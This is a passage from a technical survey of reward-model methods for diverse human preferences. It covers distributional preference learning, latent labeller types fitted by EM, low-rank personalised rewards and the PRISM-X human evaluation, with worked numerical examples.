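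One objection is that training labellers shapes the preferences being measured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is credible in the delivery game, where the values were sums of money that everyone had learned. With real labellers, nobody has an independent record of what they valued before the training, so a developer could not easily tell whether those values had changed.

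The participants' opinions give the objection some support. After the training experiment, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. Many in the partial return group apparently had doubts about the rule they were applying, and their labels fitted the formula well because they had followed instructions.

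Giving labellers no guidance also affects the data. "Which path do you prefer?" lets each person decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision, and the developer then has to guess which they chose. Telling people to ignore luck seems reasonable, since it clarifies the question without telling them what to value. Saying that shorter answers are better would tell them what to value, and feedback on practice questions can easily do the same, because someone has to decide which choices are correct.

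Training labellers to judge as the designers would is part of the job if the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement. If the labels are meant to show what the public wants, the same training could remove the evidence the developer needs. A developer could have an untrained group judge some of the same pairs. Any difference between the groups would show how much the training affected the result, but not which group is closer to people's real values.

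## Predicting a spread of rewards instead of one number

A developer can't correct a bias without knowing what it is, and often they know only that something unrecorded affects the labels. In that case, they can train the reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each response, and treat a wide range as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. It uses the same comparisons as the standard method, so it needs few extra resources, but those comparisons provide limited information about what the range means.

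### How the spread enters the loss

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. When a labeller picks A, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

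where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which looks much like the logistic function.

Suppose A's reward has a mean of 2, B's has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference is $1/0.71=1.41$, so the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2 instead, the fraction falls to $1/2.06=0.49$ and the prediction to 69%. With a standard deviation of 5, the prediction is 58%. Raising A's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 lowers the loss on a label for B from 2.54 to 1.16 and raises the loss on a label for A from 0.08 to 0.38. Training therefore widens the spread where labels often go against the means.

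For a single pair, a smaller gap between the means explains the result as well as a wider spread does. Means 0.34 apart with the original spreads also give 69%. The spread matters only when a response is compared with several others. In the 2023 simulation where each response is a number between 0 and 1, the response 0.9 is worth either 1.8 or 0, so it wins half its comparisons with 0.1 and half with 0.7, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. No single reward for 0.9 fits both results, but a wide distribution nearly does. Distributional preference learning gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8, where the hidden context mattered. Chatbot datasets often have only one pair for each prompt, so evidence about the spread has to come from similar responses to other prompts.

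The categorical version replaces the normal curve with a list of evenly spaced rewards (ten in the experiments) and a probability for each. The chance that A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's reward is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. It can represent a response that some people love and others hate, whereas a normal curve would put most of the probability on middling rewards.

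Neither version measures uncertainty due to a lack of data. A joke that splits a thousand people evenly should get a wide spread, even though the developer has plenty of data on it. If the dataset has no legal questions in Welsh, the developer knows very little about how people would rate answers to them, even if every Welsh lawyer would agree. More labels would reduce the uncertainty about the Welsh answers but not the disagreement over the joke. The spread that a network outputs for unfamiliar text is a guess like its other outputs, so a narrow spread doesn't guarantee that the reward is right.

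### The 2023 experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the dataset in which they had hidden whether each label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and first calculated the share of variation in reward that the text explains:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

For the mean-and-variance version, this was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on both combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the hidden variable in the combined data.

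A share of 0.53 does not by itself show that anything is wrong, because the categorical version gave that value for data with one objective and the mean-and-variance version gave it for data with two. The labels also do not fully determine the share, because they leave the overall level of reward for each prompt open, and that level affects how much the means vary across prompts. A developer could still reasonably compare the shares for two datasets, using the same model and training procedure for both.

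The researchers then used the spread to make the reward more cautious. They scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value the reward falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution this is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. Suppose an unsafe response is helpful but harmful, so its reward has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusal's cautious score is −0.16 and the unsafe response's is −1.13, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

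The table shows how often each reward model preferred the unsafe response in the 187 test pairs, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. All the models were trained on the combined labels.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
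| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without cautious scoring, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. With cautious scoring, the categorical model preferred the unsafe response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two percentage points in helpfulness accuracy. A developer who had recorded the objective could do better still, since the model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely preferred the unsafe response. The researchers measured only the reward models' choices and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

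Cautious scoring worked here because the responses on which the two objectives disagreed were the ones a developer would want to avoid. It does harm when a divisive response is valuable. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has the higher average reward, but its 0.01 quantile is −1 because the mention is a small nuisance to the majority. Leaving the grant out scores 0, so cautious scoring ranks that response higher. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the mention's 0.01 quantile at −16.3, although nobody values the mention at less than −1.

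### Tests against real disagreement

The hidden variable in that experiment was artificial. Zhang and colleagues tested the original mean-and-variance loss on the real disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where it predicted individual labels with 53.3% and 57.4% accuracy. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels reached 66.3% and 68.3%.

Another test measured how well each model could detect the pairs that divided people. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that people agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5. The model trained with the original loss scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Bradley–Terry models, with a small reward gap taken as a sign of disagreement, scored between 0.438 and 0.489, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to assign slightly larger gaps to the pairs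 on which people disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by using more of what the labellers had recorded. A difference in reward below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a clear preference. They trained the model to match how often labellers gave each answer. This restored accuracy to 66.4% and 68.4%, and raised the detection scores to 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.648. These detection scores are still modest, so a developer could use the models to choose which pairs to examine first, but not to decide automatically which are divisive.

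That may be enough for some purposes. The researchers used the rating model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark with an AI judge, by predicted divisiveness, and read the top 50. On 21 of them, some of the tested models had complied and others had refused, and the judge had preferred the compliant answer every time.

### What the variance means

A wide spread does not show whether people differ in taste, answer carelessly or have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices between two options cannot separate these cases, so if a distributional model appears to distinguish them, the distinction comes from the model's assumptions.

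Even the size of the spread is partly arbitrary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choices reveal only the reward gap divided by the scale of the noise. Doubling all the means and standard deviations for one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. The labels therefore cannot show that people disagree more about one prompt's answers than another's. A network may still give one prompt a larger spread, but this depends on its setup and how it generalises.

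The formula also assumes that the rewards of the two responses vary independently, although one person judges both. Consider two responses that mention the Pell Grant, one slightly clearer than the other. Each reward has a standard deviation of 2 because the topic divides people, and the clearer response has a mean reward 0.5 higher. Under independence, the clearer response would win 57% of the time. But someone who dislikes one mention will dislike the other about as much. If the correlation is 0.98, the clearer response wins 89% of the time. To match that rate with the same means, the independent model has to shrink both standard deviations to about 0.28, which hides how much people disagree about the topic. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed rewards, pairwise choices are not enough to recover the means and correlations, but choices of the best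 of three responses are.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by also asking whether each response is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1 on the reward scale, and 84% of people put a response above the low standard and 50% above the high one. The mean is then 1, because half the distribution lies above that point. In a normal distribution, 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so −1 is one standard deviation below 1, and the standard deviation is 2.

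Fang and colleagues report that their method produced better reward models and policies than the alternatives on four datasets with conflicting labels. But the datasets lacked these quality labels, so the researchers generated them from the scores of other reward models or AI judges. If a fixed score decides whether a response passes, the label for that response never varies, so it doesn't show how much people disagree. Asking several people would show this, as long as they all understood the two standards in the same way. The variance would then have a definite size, but it would still combine differences in taste with error.

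### Ratings and distributions of any shape

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's quality as a rating from 1 to 9 and uses a language model's probabilities for the nine digits as the distribution over ratings. Training raises the chance that the chosen response gets the higher rating, and the final reward is the average rating. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher across the benchmarks than the same model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

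The method also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 26.7% before training to 10.6% after it, and adding labels of good, normal or bad for each response reduced it to 5.2%. The paper interprets the variance as both the model's confidence and disagreement among annotators, but the calibration test supports only the first interpretation, since it checks whether responses fall in the right quality band.

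The loss also shows how an assumption can create a spread, because it counts a tie in ratings as a wrong prediction. Suppose everyone finds two responses equally good and the labels split 50/50. Giving both responses a rating of 5 with certainty would make the loss infinite. The best fit avoids ties, for example by giving one response a 5 and splitting the other evenly between 4 and 6. The categorical version from 2023 counts a tie as half a win, so it can fit the same labels with no spread.

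*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows the distribution of rewards to have any shape. Its model starts from a random number and refines it in steps into a possible reward, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards, which may form several clusters.

The researchers compared the samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the model's output had separate clusters for 63.2% of responses with both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. So clusters were more common when people disagreed, but they also often appeared when people nearly agreed. This model was trained on numerical ratings. For the version trained on comparisons, the researchers had to invent target rewards a fixed distance apart, so the shape of its distributions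 depends much less on the labellers.

This time, scoring cautiously by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the choice of the best response by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Skipping the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where the model's samples overlapped most was more useful, raising accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. A standard reward model can also skip pairs with close scores, so the distribution may not account for all of this gain.

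### A set of complete rewards

A separate distribution for each response does not show which opinions go together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a small set of reward functions, each of which scores every response. Reward function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to one. The set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

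$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big]-p(x,A,B)\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, the rewards that favour A should have a total weight of about 0.7.

A small set of rewards can be enough for the same reason a small poll can. If we draw $k$ people at random and weight their rewards equally, the average squared error is at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 people it is at most 0.01, however large the population. Finding a good set from the data is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with every $p$ known exactly. They therefore add rewards one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the set so far.

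On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards. The comparison assumes that a single reward predicts every labeller will choose the higher-scoring response, so its squared error is at least 0.09 when labellers split 70/30. A Bradley–Terry model could predict the 70% exactly by passing the difference in reward through a logistic curve. Halpern and colleagues use the stricter standard because a policy trained on one reward mostly follows its ranking, whatever probabilities the reward implies.

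They also show how to remove rewards that differ too much from the population without losing much calibration. The guarantee is weak when people are divided. If even the best single reward disagrees with people 30% of the time, another reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees more than 60% of the time.

Calibration treats every minority label as a real preference. If the 30% who chose B had misread the question, a calibrated set would still give a weight of 0.3 to rewards that favour the worse answer. The datasets also have few labels for each pair. With four labels, as in MultiPref, the observed share for a 70/30 pair is typically off by about 23 percentage points, although these errors partly cancel out over many pairs.

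Many different sets can fit the same shares, and Halpern and colleagues aim only to find one of them. Suppose half the labellers prefer short answers, half prefer formal ones, and each comparison varies only length or only formality. The shares would be the same whether the same people hold both preferences or the two preferences are unrelated. To tailor a model's answers to a particular person, a developer needs to know which is true, and that requires a record of who gave each label.

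## Learning separate rewards for different labellers

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can see which preferences go together in the same person. But most people give a few dozen labels at most, which is too little data to train a separate reward model for each labeller reliably. With billions of parameters, the model could match one person's labels perfectly and still predict their next choice badly. Researchers therefore have labellers share most of the model. The coarsest method sorts people into a few types and gives each type one reward.

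### Sorting labellers into hidden types

Suppose four labellers each compare five pairs of answers, with one short and one long answer in each pair. Ana picks the short answer all five times, Ben and Carla pick it four times, and Dev picks it once. The developer suspects that there are two types of people, but doesn't know who belongs to which type or how strongly each type prefers short answers. Knowing either would make the other easy to estimate. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for this situation, starts from a guess and alternates between estimating each of the two unknowns.

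Say the first guess is that the types are equally common, and that one picks the short answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. In the expectation step, the algorithm calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. Ben's answers are 3.4 times as probable under the first type as under the second, so he belongs to the first with a probability of 77%. In the maximisation step, the algorithm re-estimates the types, counting 77% of Ben towards the first and 23% towards the second. The first type now picks short answers 81% of the time and the second 47%, and 66% of people belong to the first. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The table shows each person's chance of belonging to the first type:

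| Labeller | Short answers picked | First round | Second round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 5 | 88% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Ben and Carla | 4 of 5 | 77% | 86% | 99% |
| Dev | 1 of 5 | 23% | 5% | 1% |

At the end, about three quarters of people belong to a type that picks short answers 86% of the time, and the rest belong to a type that picks them 21% of the time. No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best. If the first guess gave both types the same rate, the algorithm would assign everyone half to each type, and the types would never separate.

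Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the same idea to language models. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains one copy of the starting model for each of $K$ types. The expectation step gives labeller $i$ a probability of belonging to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

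Here $\eta_k$ is the share of people in type $k$, $c_{ij}$ is labeller $i$'s $j$-th choice, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of that choice under the reward implicit in the $k$-th model. The maximisation step sets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over labellers and trains the $k$-th model by DPO, weighting labeller $i$'s choices by $\gamma_{ik}$. The method assumes that a person's type does not affect which prompts they see. This is reasonable for contractors who receive prompts at random, but not for chatbot users who write their own.

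To test EM-DPO, the researchers simulated 1,500 labellers from four countries, using answers to international opinion polls, and gave each labeller 32 questions. For each country, they evaluated the trained model that suited it best. Compared with a single DPO model, EM-DPO predicted choices more accurately for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurately for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). Its average reward gap in favour of the chosen answer was larger for all four countries. Training on the true country labels raised accuracy only slightly more, so these countries may agree too often for separate models to help much.

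Shirali and colleagues object that EM makes training much more complicated and has no guarantees, and that recovering the types requires extra assumptions. The need for extra assumptions matters more, because EM returns types whether or not the data determine them.

### What each person has to answer

Suppose each labeller gives only one label, and 70% pick the short answer. If the starting guess is that one group picks short answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, EM stops after one round. It estimates that 54% of people pick short answers 78% of the time and the rest 61% of the time. If the starting guess is 90% and 10%, it estimates that 66% of people pick short answers 95% of the time and the rest 21% of the time. Both results fit the data perfectly, and they differ only because the starting guesses differ.

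Chidambaram and colleagues prove that comparing more kinds of response does not always solve this. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, with weights that vary from person to person. An unlimited number of people each give one comparison. If half of them have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite set, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. If the split is 80% to 20% instead, the 20% cancel out an equal share of the majority, so the choice rates are the same as if 60% had the first set and 40% were indifferent.

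Asking each person a single question, to pick the best of three responses, removes this ambiguity. Suppose half the labellers gain 2 in reward for each step from short to medium to long, and the other half lose 2. Labellers split evenly on every pair. But when they choose among all three, the medium response wins only 12% of the time, and the short and long ones win 44% each. If everyone were indifferent, each would win a third of the time.

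In economics, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights in a population, whatever its shape. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, each choice must involve at least three options, the features must vary enough in every direction, and what people see must not depend on their tastes. Very extreme weights must also be rare enough, which is true of most common distributions.

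*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) seems to contradict this. It studies full rankings of a fixed list of options. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks a favourite by the logistic rule, then picks again from what remains until the list is complete. The paper proves that a developer cannot in general recover $k$ types from rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer options. A developer therefore cannot recover two types from rankings of three responses, but can from rankings of four.

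The results differ because features make the different sets of three constrain each other. A weight that explains a choice among three poems must also explain a choice among three tax answers. Zhao and colleagues let every option have its own free score for each type, so nothing links one option to another. A developer with a single prompt and three responses is in the same situation. Adding more responses but still asking about only three at a time does not fully solve the problem. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairs or rankings of three can leave two types undetermined however long the list is. Choices from sets of two, three and four together are enough to determine them.

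However, these failures may be rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that single comparisons between pairs drawn from at least five responses can identify two types, except for certain rewards that would almost never be drawn at random. Exactly opposite tastes are one exception. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but people on two sides of a political question may come close, and the developer would then need an enormous number of labels to tell the possible explanations apart. So the claim that binary comparisons cannot identify types is too strong for two types in general, but it is probably a good guide for the divisive cases that matter most.

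| Source | What each person gives | Can the types be recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One comparison, with known features | Not in general |
| Fox and colleagues | One choice from three, with varied features | Yes, for any number of types |
| Zhao and colleagues | One ranking of the same three responses | Not in general |
| Zhao and colleagues | One ranking of the same four responses | Yes, for two types |
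| Zhao and Xia | One choice from a set of two, three or four fixed responses | Yes, for two types |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | One comparison from a fixed list of five or more | Yes, for two types, with rare exceptions |

All of these results assume an unlimited number of labellers. In a second simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, each labeller answered once, and two of the three personality types were exact opposites. When labellers chose between two options, EM-DPO predicted the choices of the opposite types with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When they chose from three, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both types, still far below the 76.0% and 77.3% achieved by training on the true types.

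Fitted types can also look convincing when they are not unique. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2008 study that fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. With four types, a unique answer is guaranteed only if there are at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the same votes equally well.

### Giving each person a mix of shared rewards

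Real tastes probably vary by degrees, and someone between two types fits neither well. A finer method keeps a small number of shared rewards but lets each person combine them in their own proportions:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The components $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_{ik}$ belong to labeller $i$. Suppose one component scores detail and another scores warmth, and response A scores 2 points higher than B on detail but 1 point lower on warmth. A labeller with a weight of 1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth has a reward gap of 1.5 and picks A 82% of the time. A labeller with weights of 0.2 and 1 has a gap of −0.6 and picks A 35% of the time. The hidden types are a special case in which each person has a weight of 1 on one component and 0 on the rest.

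*LoRe* (2025) builds on this formula, which mathematicians call low-rank because a table of everyone's rewards for every response can be rebuilt from only $K$ columns. The saving is very large. Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, report that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters turns each prompt and response into 4,096 features. With 1,500 labellers, and leaving out any network that everyone shares, the developer has to fit:

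| Design | Numbers per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A full reward model for each person | 7 billion | 10.5 trillion |
| A shared network with a separate final layer for each person | 4,096 | 6.1 million |
| A shared network and five shared components | 5 | 27,980 |

The last total consists of 20,480 numbers for the components and 7,500 for the weights. For a new person, the developer can freeze the components and fit only that person's five weights.

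*PAL* (2024) describes tastes as places on a map. A network places each response at a point, each labeller has an ideal point, and people prefer the response closer to their ideal. The ideal point is itself a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes, with weights that add up to one. This looks different from the formula above but fits it. With $u$ the position of a response and $a$ the labeller's ideal, the reward is

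$$-\lVert u-a\rVert^2=-\lVert u\rVert^2+2\,u\cdot a-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. The remaining terms are one that everyone shares and a sum of the response's coordinates, weighted by the person's ideal. The squared term lets the model represent someone who wants a medium amount of something. A person whose ideal is 200 words prefers a 100-word answer to a 500-word one, but prefers 250 words to 100. A simple weight on length could only represent a preference for ever longer or ever shorter answers.

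*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives the reward model a second input, a short list of numbers that describes the labeller, instead of storing weights for each person. A separate network, called an encoder, computes the list from a few of the labeller's comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the steps. A language model converts both responses in each comparison to feature vectors, and the encoder combines all the pairs and labels and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the list. The variance allows for the possibility that a few comparisons fit several people. The model needs no retraining for a new labeller, because the encoder can compute the list from their comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement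 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also gives the list to the policy, so the chatbot behaves differently for different people.

The 2024 paper describes a problem that affects every method here. Choices alone don't determine the scale of a person's reward, so the fitted scales may differ widely between people, and this can make it unstable to train one policy for all of them. The paper uses a classification scheme to keep each person's rewards within bounds, which makes training easier but does not reveal who cares more.

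The components also have no fixed meaning. A developer could replace "detail" and "warmth" with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get the same predictions. It is therefore risky to name a fitted component and then describe people by how much of it they want.

### How many comparisons one person must give

Learning a separate final layer for each person would take a lot of data. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a person's own comparisons determine their reward, but only if there are at least as many varied comparisons as weights, and how often the person would choose each response is known exactly. With 4,096 weights, each person would have to compare at least 4,096 different pairs, several times each. Participants in PRISM supplied about 28 comparisons each. A layer with 4,096 weights can usually fit 28 labels perfectly, even if the person chose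 at random.

Five weights are much easier to estimate, but 28 comparisons are still too few to estimate them precisely. Suppose two responses differ independently on each component, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person has a weight of 0.45 on all five, so the typical reward gap between responses is about 1. After 28 comparisons, the standard error on each weight is about 0.42, nearly as large as the weight itself. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 500 comparisons.

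The usual way to avoid fitting noise is to start from the population average and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. If true weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate after 28 comparisons moves about a third of the way from the average to the value estimated from the person's labels alone. A personal model fitted this way will be close to the shared one for most people, so we should expect only a small gain from it. The variational paper reports that choosing informative questions through active learning significantly reduces the number of comparisons needed to adapt to a new person.

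Sharing components also risks missing rare preferences, because the developer learns the components from everyone's labels and they mostly describe common differences between people. If 1% of people care about something that none of the five components measures, no choice of weights can express it, however many comparisons those people give.

A developer who wants only the population's average reward needs much less data from each person, because random errors in the individual estimates cancel out as long as they aren't biased in one direction. Aiyer and Shao show that the most obvious method is biased. It estimates each person's reward gap from repeated comparisons, forces the estimate into the allowed range, and averages the results. Cutting off the high estimates pulls the average down, so the number of repeats per person has to grow with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference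 in average reward that the developer wants to detect.

One of their corrections is simple enough to do by hand. If a person picks A in $W$ out of $d$ repeats, estimate their gap as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W-H_{d-W}\big),\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

with $H_0=0$ and $\beta$ a rationality coefficient that everyone shares and the developer knows. With $\beta=1$, four wins out of five give 1.08, and five out of five give 2.28, where the usual log odds would be infinite. For people who choose A 75% of the time, the true gap is 1.10. These estimates average 1.01 with five repeats and 1.09 with ten. The remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the repeats needed grow only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. The method assumes that the repeats are independent.

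### A test on the people who gave the labels

Most evidence for personal rewards comes from simulated labellers. The main exception uses PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues built to link each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Before talking to any model, each participant answered demographic questions, described their values, and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. The sample includes 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and smaller groups from many other countries. It still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Participants wrote their own prompts. In some conversations they could discuss anything, and in others they had to choose a topic connected to their values or one that people around them disagree about.

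Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings. In all, 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, pooled together;
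- the same model trained with P-DPO, which adds a personal code for each participant;
- a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt described the participant.

P-DPO also builds each labeller's code from shared components. The code is a set of ten vectors placed before the prompt, calculated as $e_i=V\cdot w_i$, where $V$ contains the shared components and $w_i$ contains the labeller's weights. Training uses each label twice, once with the labeller's own code and once with a generic code that the model can use for people who weren't in the training data.

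| Model | Chosen as best first response | Average rating compared with the generic model (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on participants' pooled ratings, with no personalisation, therefore accounted for three quarters of the personal model's gain over the generic one. Of the participants who chose one of the two fine-tuned models, pooled or personal, 53% preferred the personal one. The difference in their ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first after a full conversation was not. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more a week for the personal model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the generic one.

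Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than one might expect. They also point out that the pooled model may already be partly personalised. People who write different prompts want different things, so a model can learn what the typical person who asks about religion wants without knowing who is asking. This would narrow the gap between the two models if participants returned to their old topics. The gap may also be small because 28 comparisons per person are too few for a model to learn much about how each person differs from the average.

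Response length also explains part of the results. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

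Participants' inconsistency limits how well any personal reward could perform. In the same session, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the same model came first on both measures in 68.8% of cases. In the original PRISM data, participants had also sometimes scored identical responses differently.

These results come from one small language model and one method. Personal rewards might work better with a denser dataset. Kirk and colleagues mention Community Alignment, a 2026 dataset of 233,000 comparisons in several languages, collected from representative samples in five countries.

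### Simulated labellers

The variational paper reports an improvement of 10% to 25% over earlier methods on simulated robots and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. Kirk and colleagues list it among several personalisation methods that researchers usually test on users simulated by language models. Such tests can easily overstate how well a method works. A simulated labeller told to prefer short answers does so every time, and if another is told the opposite, a shared reward is bound to fail one of them.

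*PRISM-X* measures how well this substitute works. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, using their PRISM profile, and judge the same four models. The simulated rankings closely matched the human ones when averaged over all participants, but were poor for individuals. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. This rose to 40.1% when it read the participant's real conversations, but the pooled model then ranked above the personal one overall, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

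The simulated users also chose the first model on the list in 44.9% of their own conversations and the last in 7.2%, while real people showed only a slight lean towards the last position. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model, but the choices still contain much less information about what any particular person would want. A test on simulated labellers can therefore show that an algorithm recovers the differences someone built into the data, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot's eventual users differ in the same way.

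### Predicting tastes from who someone is

A developer with no comparisons from a new person may still know their age, country or stated values, and can put these in the prompt. *PRISM-X* tested two ways of doing this. Half the participants with a prompted model got one whose prompt included only their demographics, such as age, gender and employment. The other half got one whose prompt included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their demographics, stated preferences and earlier conversations. The demographic version had an average rating of 52, while the profile version averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Both prompted versions wrote unusually short answers, which probably accounts for much of the demographic version's lower rating. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so the result may not apply to leading chatbots.

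Even a perfect model of group averages can predict individual preferences poorly. Suppose 60% of older people prefer formal answers and 60% of younger people prefer casual ones. Choosing a style by age satisfies 60% of people, compared with 50% for a single style. But if everyone has a firm preference and picks the style they like 88% of the time, one comparison from a person identifies their preferred style 88% of the time, and the majority of three comparisons does so 96% of the time. Age would then add very little, and relying on it alone would give 40% of each group the wrong style. Real differences between groups may be even smaller, as they were in the PluriHarms ratings.

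Groups sometimes differ in useful ways. Kirk and colleagues cite research finding that Reddit users rewarded informality and PRISM participants penalised it, so a reward model trained on one population could mislead a developer who serves the other. A group average is a sensible starting point for someone who has given no labels, as long as their own choices can quickly override it.

People also find some of these methods less acceptable than others. Participants rated the acceptability of different kinds of personalisation from 0 to 100. Methods that use stated preferences, given as ratings or in writing, averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

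### Tastes that change

Every model so far gives each person one fixed reward, but someone who wants a terse answer while debugging code may want a patient one when they are ill. One version of *PAL* lets a person's ideal point depend on the prompt. This takes more data, because each person's labels have to cover several situations. If the 28 comparisons from earlier were split evenly across four unrelated topics, each topic would have seven, and the standard error on each weight would double to 0.83.

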